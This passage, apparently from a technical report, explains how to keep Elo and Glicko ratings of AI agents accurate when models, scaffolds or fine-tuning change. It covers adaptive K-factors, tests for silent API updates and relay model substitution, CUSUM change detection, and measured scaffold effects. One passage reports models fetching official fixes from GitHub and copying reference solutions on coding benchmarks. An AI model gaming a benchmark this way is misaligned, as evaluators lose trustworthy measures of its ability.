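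The exact size of the increase matters most early on. After ten games, the rating has covered 45% of a jump with a deviation of 100, 65% with 150 and 88% with 300. After 50 games, the shares are 81%, 90% and 97%, so a rough guess is good enough if the agent will play that many games.

Raising the rating deviation after a change makes the estimate less accurate if the change turns out to make little or no difference, as when GPT-3.5-Turbo moved by only six points between versions. The rater has then discarded good evidence, and after 50 games the typical error is about 44 points, compared with 26 if the rater had left the deviation alone.

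Raising the agent's deviation also protects its opponents' ratings. In Glicko, one player's gain need not equal the other's loss, so an uncertain agent's rating can change a lot while its opponents' ratings hardly change. If the opponents have deviations of 30, they lose roughly 14 points in total over the agent's first 50 games, compared with about 136 under Elo with K = 32.

The rater should also end the current rating period when the AI system changes, because Glicko treats strength as constant within a period. Glickman found that Glicko works best with about five to ten games per player in each period, so a period that spans a change could mix several games by the old system with several by the new one. Hua and colleagues avoid this by updating the deviation after every match.

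A gradual rollout is harder to handle because two models may be answering under one name at the same time. Cowan gives the example of Alice and Abi, who share an online game account and play at different strengths. A rating system that assumes a single strength cannot represent such an account. If the stronger player always won, a win and a loss against the same steady opponent would place the account at exactly that opponent's strength, and a later win against somebody stronger would then be impossible. Real rating systems avoid this contradiction because they allow for luck, but they would settle on a blend of the two models' strengths, so it is better to record which model played each game.

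### Adaptive K-factors

Raters who want to keep plain Elo can change K instead. In *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) used 4.6 million online Ludo games to test schedules that lower K as a player gains experience. They adopted K = 60 for a player's first five games, 30 for the next five and 16 after that, though several alternatives predicted results about equally well.

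At K = 16, an agent's first ten games after a model replacement would close about 21% of the gap. If the rater reset the agent's game count to zero at the change, those ten games would close about 49%. Resetting the count is a cruder version of raising the deviation, but it needs no new software.

Other rules raise K without being told about a change. Rochet (2026), in *Predicting sports outcomes*, a master's thesis, tested several of them. One responds to persistent prediction errors. After each game it updates a running average of the errors e = S − E,

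D' = (1 − η)D + ηe,

and sets

K = Kmin + (Kmax − Kmin) × |D| / (|D| + c),

where c is now a constant that controls how readily K rises. If wins and losses are in line with the predictions, the errors cancel and D stays near zero. If a player keeps beating the predictions, D grows and so does K.

But D is noisy too. Rochet's calibration for his leagues of 20 players gave η = 0.05, c = 0.1 and a K between 20 and 60. In even games each error is +0.5 or −0.5, so luck alone gives D a standard deviation of about 0.08, and K averages about 34 for a player who hasn't changed. After a 150-point jump the errors average 0.2 at first, and ten games later D averages at most 0.08, which is within one standard deviation of the noise. The rule is therefore slow to distinguish a large jump from luck.

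Another of Rochet's rules raises K when recent errors vary a lot around their average. This can work for a weak player who suddenly starts winning, but not in even games, where every error has the same size before and after a jump. A third rule raises K when a change alarm goes off.

Rochet tested the rules against a well-chosen constant K in 30 simulated scenarios, running 100 seasons of each. The persistent-error rule reduced the average rating error from 82 to 76 points in the longer four-player league, and from 93 to 89 in the longer 20-player league. The gains were largest around abrupt changes. But some of the improvement must come from the start of the season, because every player began with the same rating and a larger K also corrects those initial errors faster.

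Better ratings did not lead to better predictions. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, was slightly worse in the four-player league (0.2131 against 0.2128) and almost unchanged in the other. On real basketball results, only one of the five formula-based rules had a better average Brier score than constant K. Rochet also tested nine methods that replayed past games to find the best K, and all predicted worse than the constant. One raised K quickly after a simulated shock but did not readily lower it again.

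These findings are a reason to be sceptical of rules that infer a change from game results alone. They are much less relevant to raising K on a known date, because the rater then doesn't have to work out from a few noisy games whether anything changed.

### Revising past ratings

Some methods go back and correct old ratings when new results arrive. Rémi Coulom's Whole-History Rating (2008) gives each player a separate rating for each point in time and finds the set of ratings that maximises

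Σ ln P(result) − Σ (R(t) − R(t−1))² / (2c²),

where the first sum runs over all games and the second over all players and time steps. The first sum rewards ratings that explain the results, and the second penalises ratings that move a lot between one time and the next. TrueSkill Through Time, also from 2008, applies the same idea to TrueSkill by passing information backwards as well as forwards through the record until the estimates settle.

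A retrospective fit is most useful for estimating past strength. Games played after March are evidence of how strong a player was in March, but a sequential system never uses them to revise its March rating. A rater should therefore use a retrospective fit to estimate how much earlier model replacements changed an agent's strength, and can then use those past jumps to choose J for the next replacement.

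Retrospective methods help less with the agent's current rating because the agent has no later games to draw on. If the opponents' strengths are known, a retrospective method and a filter with the same assumptions give nearly the same current rating. The retrospective method's advantage comes from using later games to revise the opponents' ratings. Suppose the agent beats a newcomer rated 1200 just after the change, and the newcomer's later games show that its strength was 1300 all along. A retrospective method then raises the agent's rating to reflect the stronger opponent, while Glicko and TrueSkill don't revise the original update.

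Retrospective methods also have trouble with sudden jumps, because they penalize large changes in ability from one game to the next. With routine growth of 2.6 points per game and long records before and after the change, the fitted curve for our agent would be about 75 points too high just before the change and 75 points too low just after it. The error would take about 93 games to halve in each direction. As with a filter, the remedy is to allow a much larger step at the date of the change, so that the penalty no longer ties the new ratings closely to the old ones.

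### Using the quality of individual moves

The methods described so far use only who won. DD-Elo, the method by Zhou and colleagues mentioned earlier, also uses how well the players moved. A chess engine measures each move's *centipawn loss*, which is how much worse the move leaves the position than the engine's best move would, in hundredths of a pawn. DD-Elo compares this loss with the average for a player of that rating. Good moves by the player count as evidence that the rating is too low, and good moves by the opponent count as evidence against this. Moves carry less weight when the players are badly matched.

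The evidence accumulates during the game, and each time the total reaches an upper or lower boundary, DD-Elo records a fixed reward or penalty. If D is now the sum of these in one game, the correction Δ and the published rating are

Δ' = λΔ + D

published rating = Elo rating + Δ'.

The factor λ is below 1, so old corrections fade, which also limits the size of Δ. If one game can contribute at most d points, Δ can never exceed d/(1 − λ). With d = 2 and λ = 0.9, for example, the published rating could never be more than 20 points from the Elo rating. After a 150-point jump, the Elo rating itself would still have to move at least 130 points for the published rating to catch up.

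Zhou and colleagues used about 10 million rated games played on Lichess in January 2019 by 429,000 active players. They left out the fastest kinds of game and the less active players. During periods of changing skill, the correction matched the direction of the trend 53.4% of the time on average, with a median of 57.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, 74% of the total correction, measured as the area between the two rating curves, went in the right direction, so the wrong corrections tended to be small. The lead over Elo had a median of 0.20 games and a mean of 0.28.

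Zhou and colleagues identified periods of changing skill by smoothing each player's Elo curve and looking for sustained rises and falls. They used a moving average centred on each game, so it included later games as well as earlier ones. A player who had improved but whose Elo rating had not yet risen would not count as improving, so the test leaves out the cases where a faster method would be most useful. A lucky winning streak could also count as real improvement, and DD-Elo would then get credit for moving away from the player's true skill faster than Elo did.

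Measuring how soon DD-Elo reaches a player's true strength would require players whose strength changed by a known amount on a known date, such as chess programs switched to a different version. Zhou and colleagues also compared DD-Elo only with plain Elo, so it is unclear whether move quality would help a rater who already raises the rating deviation at each change.

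## Detecting changes that were not announced

A rater can raise the rating deviation at a change only if somebody knows when it happened. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how companies that host models can alter the weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the endpoint, the address to which programs send requests. The rater then has to look for the change from outside.

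A test can often show within a day or two, for less than a cent a day, whether the served system now gives different outputs to the same inputs. Finding out whether its ability has changed, so that it wins more or fewer matches, usually takes dozens or hundreds of rated games. A system whose ability has changed must also give different outputs, but outputs can change with little effect on ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating, for example, moved by only six points when OpenAI replaced the model.

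### What version logs leave out

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. Eight keep public release notes, but these mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine (the paper gives both figures) document changes in how an existing version behaves. Two publish a list of which dated version each general name points to. DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a rating filed under that name could contain results from ten different models.

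None of the nine gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request is the one the company names. The hosting company Replicate does better. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a string computed from the deployment's contents, and keeps older versions available. A rater who records the hash with each result can later confirm that the deployment is the same. For most other services, the rater has to test the outputs to detect a change.

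### Comparing log probabilities

The first tests of this kind used benchmarks. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that such a comparison takes thousands of queries and that the versions were openly different. A later project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

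Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect such changes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. To test an endpoint, the researchers send it the letter "x", request one token back and record these log probabilities.

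Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed, because the other requests a server handles at the same time affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different chips. A single different reading is therefore no evidence of a change. The test collects N readings from each of two periods and averages each token's log probability within each period. It then takes the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and the mean of these differences over all tokens is the statistic S.

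To judge whether S is large, a permutation test pools all 2N readings, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N and recalculates S. If the readings from both periods came from the same distribution, the S from the real split should be similar to those from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They scored each test by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed copy a higher statistic than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test based on log probabilities reached 0.915, accuracy on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and a test that compares longer sampled answers reached 0.670. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly testing for a year would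 cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the sampled answers. All three tests had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and changes the weights far less than the ordinary kind.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each hour they compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them, and they recorded a suspected change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A strict rule was needed because an ordinary 5% significance level, applied every hour, would produce more than one false alarm per endpoint per day. The strict rule also makes the field test much less sensitive than the laboratory one, since an S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about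 2.7.

The rule found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved models with public weights. Most of the endpoints served such models, but those endpoints also had a higher rate, at about 1.1 changes a year compared with 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Azure. Public weights therefore do not guarantee a fixed system, because the host can still change the numerical precision, the software or the prompt.

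No provider confirmed any of the 37. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one alarm was probably harmless. On that endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts text to tokens and back.

The test also misses changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. It needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider can also refuse such short requests, as OpenAI began to do for some models on OpenRouter in September 2025.

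### Tests that need only text

In February 2026, much of the same team published a test that works without log probabilities (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature zero, a model should always pick its most probable token, so an ordinary prompt gives the same answer every time, even after a slight change in the weights. On a border input, the answer flips between the tied tokens, and a slight change in the weights is enough to break the tie.

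A tester can find border inputs without inside knowledge of the model by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that gave more than one answer. The tester then collects 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts. At each check, the tester requests three new answers per prompt and compares their frequencies with those of the reference answers.

The new test reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only test reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. The new test also reached 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step.

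In the field, the method found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog independently supports one of these findings. It records that on 29 January the company redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method counted a change only if answers were stable for at least four days before and after it, so it would have missed any change that lasted less than four days. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, 22% yielded no usable border input, including two where the service hid the model's reasoning and therefore the first token.

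Relays resell access to other companies' models, and a dishonest one can substitute a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tests for this by asking the relay to choose from short lists of, for example, numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the frequencies work as a fingerprint. The audit asks each of five such questions 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. It runs a chi-squared test for each question and then combines the five p-values.

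Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four models they studied most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048. Collecting the reference answers added a one-time cost of up to $0.96. A rater can use the same test on a single endpoint by storing reference answers while the endpoint's rating is known to be valid. But all 240 substitutions were complete replacements, so the results don't measure how well the audit would detect a light fine-tuning of the same model.

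A change in settings can also make a model fail the audit. When Miao and colleagues added a formatting instruction, such as a request for JSON, without changing the model, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% under minor changes like a neutral system prompt. A rater should treat such a failure as a sign of a real change, since settings are part of the system, but the change may not affect how well an agent writes code.

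Selective routing is harder to detect, because a relay that recognises the five questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduce this risk by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. They take one answer per prompt from the endpoint and rank it among many answers from a copy of the model they run themselves. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest. The method needs the model's weights, so it can't check a closed model.

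Honest providers can also serve some requests differently from others. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If such a bug affected 16% of an agent's games and the agent lost all of them, its win rate would fall from 50% to 42%, a loss of about 56 rating points. A test with a few samples a day could easily miss such a bug.

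### Looking for a change in ability

None of these tests gives a result in rating points. To get one, the rater has to use the *residuals*, S − E, where S is the actual score of a game and E is the expected score. After an improvement, the residuals average more than zero, but a lucky streak also raises the average above zero for a while.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control, adds up the evidence until it is too strong to put down to luck. The rater first chooses a change worth finding, here a gain of 100 points. After each game the running total W becomes

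W' = max(0, W + ln(P₁/P₀)),

where P₀ is the probability of the observed result at the old rating and P₁ its probability at a rating 100 points higher. The test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Resetting negative totals to zero stops a long quiet period from building up a deficit that a later improvement would have to work off.

Against an equal opponent, the old system wins 50% of its games, and a system improved by 100 points wins 64%. A win adds ln(0.64/0.5), or about 0.247, to W, and a loss subtracts 0.329. Both steps equal 0.576 × (S − E − 0.071), where S − E is the residual and 0.071 is a small allowance. While the system is unchanged, W falls by an average of 0.041 per game and keeps returning to zero. After a 100-point gain, it rises by an average of 0.0398 per game.

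The threshold h determines how often the test gives a false alarm. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that the average number of games before a false alarm is at least e^h, or about 1,100 even games when h = 7. A higher threshold also delays detection. After a real 100-point gain, W rises by an average of 0.0398 per game, so it needs roughly 7/0.0398, or about 175 games, to reach the threshold.

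The guarantee is very conservative, however. If we approximate W by a continuous random walk, the average time to a false alarm at h = 7 is closer to 30,000 games. At h = 4 it is still over 1,200, and the detection delay drops to about 100 games. A rater is better off choosing the threshold by simulating even games than by relying on e^h.

The wait for a false alarm also varies widely around its average. According to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, the wait is roughly exponentially distributed, so many false alarms come early. If the average wait is 1,200 games, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 is about 8%. Adding a second total to detect losses roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

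The delay depends strongly on the size of the change. With h = 7, a gain of 150 points takes about 90 games to detect. A gain of 50 points takes around 600, because W then has almost no upward drift and reaches the threshold only by chance.

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that no method with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM, provided the results are independent and the rater has correctly specified the behaviour before and after the change. A rater who has only wins and losses therefore can't shorten that delay by switching formulas without accepting more false alarms. For the agent that completes five rated tasks a week, 175 games take 35 weeks, and its developer may have replaced the model twice more by then.

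The rater must also calculate E from a frozen copy of the old rating. Suppose E came instead from a moving Elo rating with K = 32, which halves a gap in about 15 games. After a 100-point gain, W would rise by only about 0.3 on average before the residuals became too small to push it further, so the rating would adjust to the change without setting off the alarm.

### A probability for each date

CUSUM gives an alarm but no probability that the alarm is right. Bayesian changepoint detection starts with a prior probability for each possible date of the change and updates it with the results. Each date k gets the weight

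prior(k) × product of P₁/P₀ over all games from k onwards.

The weight for no change so far is its prior probability. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability of each possible change date. Albert Shiryaev developed the version that Veeravalli and Banerjee describe. In it, a change that hasn't happened yet is equally likely before each game, and the alarm goes off when the probability that a change has happened passes a threshold.

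The main benefit for a rater is that outside evidence can enter through the prior. Suppose the agent wins 32 of its 50 games after a certain date, all against equal opponents. Those results are about 7.3 times as likely after a 100-point gain as without one. If the date had nothing special about it and a prior of 1 in 500, its probability rises to only 1.4%. If an output test had gone off that day and the rater therefore gave a 100-point gain a prior of 10%, the probability rises to 45%. (Both figures ignore all other dates.)

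Without such evidence, the Bayesian method is hardly faster. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's approximation, expecting one change per 500 games adds 0.002 to the 0.0398 that each game contributes, which shortens the wait by about 5%. The rater also has to specify how large the change might be, as in CUSUM.

### Changed tasks and changed opponents

Residuals can drift for reasons unrelated to the system. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of measurement failures, lists silent updates by a provider, shifts in the inputs, and prompts that grow longer over time. All three can lower output quality, and error-rate monitoring detects none of them.

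Suppose an agent wins 64% of its matches on short tasks and 36% on long ones, and half the tasks are short. It wins 50% overall. If three quarters of the tasks are short next month, it wins 57%, which looks like a gain of about 49 Elo points. Its win rate also rises if its opponents get worse without anyone announcing it. CUSUM will eventually raise an alarm in either case, correctly indicating that the old expected scores no longer fit, but the alarm is not evidence that the agent has changed.

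Using separate expected scores for short and long tasks would fix the first problem, if the rater has recorded the kind of task. Running a control would address both problems. The control is a second system that cannot have changed, such as an open model on the rater's own hardware, and the rater runs it on the same tasks against the same opponents. If the control's residuals also shift, the tasks or the opponents have probably changed. LMSYS used the March version of GPT-4 as a control in 2023.

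Results can also depend on each other. Ten tasks from one code repository may all fail for the same reason, but CUSUM would count them as ten independent pieces of evidence. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests comparing each observation with the value predicted from earlier ones. A simpler precaution is to count the ten tasks as one result.

### Combining logs, output tests and results

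Version logs are free but incomplete. Output tests are fast but don't measure ability, and residuals measure ability slowly. A rater can use each where the others are weak:

1. Store with every rated result the model identifier that the endpoint returned, the version of the scaffold, the settings and the kind of task. Use dated model versions where they exist. If a log shows a change, no detection is needed and the rater can go straight to testing the changed system.
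2. Run an output test on the endpoint every day, with log probabilities if they are available and border inputs or multiple-choice questions if not. Check the terms of service first, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had clauses that ban benchmarking or could be read that way.
3. Run CUSUM in both directions against a frozen rating, with a control system on the same tasks.
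4. If only the output test goes off, repeat it to rule out a passing fault, then mark the date and compare results before and after it. Raise the rating deviation, as for an announced change.
5. If only CUSUM goes off, look at the control, the mix of tasks and the opponents before blaming the system. If all three are steady, check the scaffold's history, because a test of the model's endpoint can't see a change in the software around it.
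6. If both go off, treat the date from the output test as the date of a structural change and start a new version of the entry there.

An output test's most useful result is the date of the change. Fifty games against an equally strong opponent measure an agent's ability with a standard deviation of about 49 points, so a 100-point gain since a known date is about two standard deviations. Without the date, CUSUM would need two to three and a half times as many games to detect the same gain.

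This works best for raters who call the model's endpoint themselves. Raters of another company's finished agent usually cannot send a one-token prompt to the model inside it. They can still ask the whole agent multiple-choice questions, but its scaffold may rewrite the questions or the answers. Nobody has yet published detection rates for that use.

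## Judging how far a new scaffold, fine-tuning or a new model is likely to move capability

A rater who knows when a system changed still has to decide how far to trust the old rating. The old rating is a good guide if changes of that kind usually move ability by ten points, but not if they move it by two hundred. The worked examples assumed jumps of about 150 points, but several teams have now run the same model in different scaffolds, or different models in the same scaffold, and their results allow a better estimate. Most of these teams report the percentage of tasks passed, which the rater first has to convert into rating points.

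### Converting pass rates into rating points

For the conversion, we treat each task as an opponent with a fixed rating. If every task has the rating Q, the expected-score formula gives the share p of tasks that a system rated R will pass. Solving it for the ratings gives

R − Q = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of passing. When two systems attempt the same tasks, Q cancels out:

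rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(odds₂ / odds₁).

Suppose a system's pass rate rises from 45.9% to 55.4%. Its odds of passing go from 0.85 to 1.24, a gain of about 66 rating points. A rise from 49.0% to 73.2% is a gain of about 181 points.

The same gain in percentage points can change the rating by different amounts. Going from 50% to 55% adds 35 rating points, while going from 90% to 95% adds 130. The conversion becomes unreliable close to 100%, where going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds 121 rating points for passing just one more task in a thousand.

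The formula also doesn't account for differences in task difficulty, so it understates changes. Suppose half the tasks are rated 200 points above a system and half 200 points below it, so the system passes 50% overall. If the system improves by 100 points, it passes about 60%, which the formula converts to a gain of only 74 points.

The converted figures apply to ratings built from passing and failing tasks. Arena votes also reflect the length, tone and formatting of responses, so a 66-point gain on coding tasks does not predict a 66-point gain on Arena.

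### Large differences between scaffolds

One of the largest gaps between scaffolds in a controlled experiment comes from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another has the model play a planner, an actor and a rater in turn, and the third makes it write a complete plan before it starts.

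On the 86 harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The gap of 28 percentage points converts to about 246 rating points.

However, that figure excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, which mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. If the crashed runs count as failures, the gap is 14 percentage points. With a working interface, the gap would probably be closer to 28, but the fault occurred when the model fetched web pages, so the excluded runs may not have been typical. The other four models had gaps of 6 to 20 percentage points on the same questions when crashes counted as failures.

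Another often-quoted gap comes from SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether an agent can resolve real issues in software repositories. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 45.9% of the tasks with SEAL, a standard scaffold for comparing models, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Both numbers come from a leaderboard kept by the vendor Morph, so this was not a controlled experiment.

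The same paper collects even larger gaps. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, an older set of repository tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one. The gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 percentage points.

### Small differences between scaffolds

Other experiments found little or no difference. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes with 50% success. In February 2026 it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the two best-known commercial ones. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. Triframe generates several possible actions before each step and executes the one it rates highest.

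METR then resampled its results many times to see how often one scaffold beat another. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, in case the smaller budget had limited it, but the time horizon barely changed.

This is good evidence that the commercial scaffolds were not much better on METR's tasks, but weaker evidence that the scaffolds were equal, because a test can miss a moderate difference. METR also notes that its versions of the two products were still rough, and that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas the agent works alone on METR's tasks.

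*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), presented at ICML, compared two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for a given model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from zero. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a new scaffold can greatly change an agent's token use while hardly affecting its capability rating.

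*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of three models, each run in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks in a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 percentage points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a task was solved, compared with 2.7% for the model.

Those figures make scaffolds look less important than they are. Most of the variance came from differences between tasks (32%) and between runs (65%), so even the choice of model accounts for a small share. The pass rates were also high, which makes gaps in percentage points look small. In rating points, the gaps are about 47 for GLM-5.3, 99 for Kimi K3 and 126 for Inkling. GLM-5.3's gap is within the noise, but Inkling's is nearly twice the 66 points between SEAL and Claude Code. Estimates of scaffold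 effects therefore disagree partly because they compare percentage points at different pass rates.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives the best basis for estimating the typical effect of a scaffold change because it includes reruns of unchanged systems. Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model a single command-line tool. Four of the models attempted 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In eight of the twelve comparisons between pairs of scaffolds, the results ruled out a gap of more than 5 percentage points in either direction.

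On a separate set of 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of them, and so did rerunning the same system. A list of tasks that an agent newly passes or fails after a scaffold change is therefore weak evidence that the scaffold caused the difference.

Converted into rating points, the twelve differences have a median of about 23, a root mean square of 44 and a maximum of 85. Some of this variation is due to chance, so the real effects were probably a little smaller. A J of about 45 therefore seems reasonable for a switch between two well-developed coding scaffolds, far below the 150 used in the worked examples.

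### Why the results disagree

These experiments differ most importantly in how bad their worst scaffold was. In their own experiment, Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. They deliberately made one scaffold bare, with no retries of failed tool calls, context compression or error recovery. Moving from the bare scaffold to the fullest one raised pass rates by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, or about 60 to 94 rating points.

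In the same experiment, changing the model within one scaffold moved the pass rate by only 2.5 to 5 percentage points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that scaffolds often matter more than models for long tasks. But they chose three models close together on a leaderboard and three scaffolds with very different designs, which makes that result likely. They do not claim the ratio is universal.

A simple scaffold need not perform badly. In Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Claude Code and the minimal mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points on average. Scaffolds seem to hurt performance when they fail to connect the model to the task. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The adapter alone made a difference of over 400 rating points, and a developer who fixed such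 a fault could see a similar jump.

Starace's ReAct scaffold had a different web browser from the other two scaffolds and no text editor, so its low score may have come from its tools as well as from how it organised the work. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus did about equally well with both. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, got 86% of the harder questions right with the scaffold that wrote a complete plan first and 75% with the one that used a planner, actor and rater. The tools cannot explain this difference of about 123 rating points.

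Internet access can inflate scores if the answers are online. Liu and Han discarded early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models and cut off network access because the models had fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. On the original SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a model had copied reference solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those tasks. A scaffold with good web tools would have had an advantage on that benchmark, though nobody has shown that this explains Claude Code's lead over SEAL.

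Context management matters most when a model reaches a length limit. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Many of the model's responses hit the output limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not have this problem, and on the hard tasks it scored 14 percentage points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

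The effect of a scaffold also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The value was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but only 0.151 on the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web. Both estimates are rough, with intervals of 0.631 to 0.947 and 0.004 to 0.577, but they are still a reason not to apply the 45-point figure from coding to a browsing agent.

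Some of the reported effects are probably noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, on 15 customer-service tasks, changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average score by 0.267, while rerunning an unchanged Claude Sonnet system moved its score by 0.133. Reporting the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds makes this worse. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest score would still exceed the lowest by about 5 points on average.

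A scaffold's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. On the harder questions, the strongest of the three Claude models gained the most, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the weakest of the three models tested was the most sensitive to its scaffold. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of four scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark.

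### Routine updates and instructions that agents rewrite

The experiments above mostly compare different scaffolds, but a rater more often faces a new release of the same one. Popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, according to work by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that Liu and Han cite. In that work, 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain with a fixed model, and token use nearly doubled. A J of 20 or so seems reasonable for an ordinary release, unless the release notes describe a new tool or a fix for a serious fault.

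Some agents also change their own scaffolds. A *skill* is a short document of expert instructions that an agent loads when a task needs it, and developers increasingly let models maintain these documents. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve them, 30 times in a row, without test results or other feedback. Each model then used its rewritten skills on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software engineering.

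Every model got worse, and the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after 30. Individual models lost between 10.3 and 23.0 percentage points after 30 rewrites. For an agent that started at a 50% pass rate, the average losses would be about 50 and 104 rating points.

Guo and colleagues also worked out what the skills had lost. They had each model write ten skills from the topic alone, to find out what it would have written without the expert's version. After 30 rewrites, 84% of the expert's points that appeared in all ten of these documents survived, compared with 23% of the points that appeared in none. The models had removed much of what they needed the expert for. Restoring the lost points that appeared in none of the ten documents recovered most of the lost pass rate on SkillsBench.

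These losses apply to unchecked rewriting. An agent that keeps an edit only when its test results improve might gain instead. Either way, the changes happen between official releases, so a rater who records only the scaffold's version number will miss them.

### Fine-tuning

The effect of fine-tuning depends on how closely the rated tasks resemble the training. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on tasks for junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. An automated grader marks each piece of work against usually more than 100 criteria, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the work meets.

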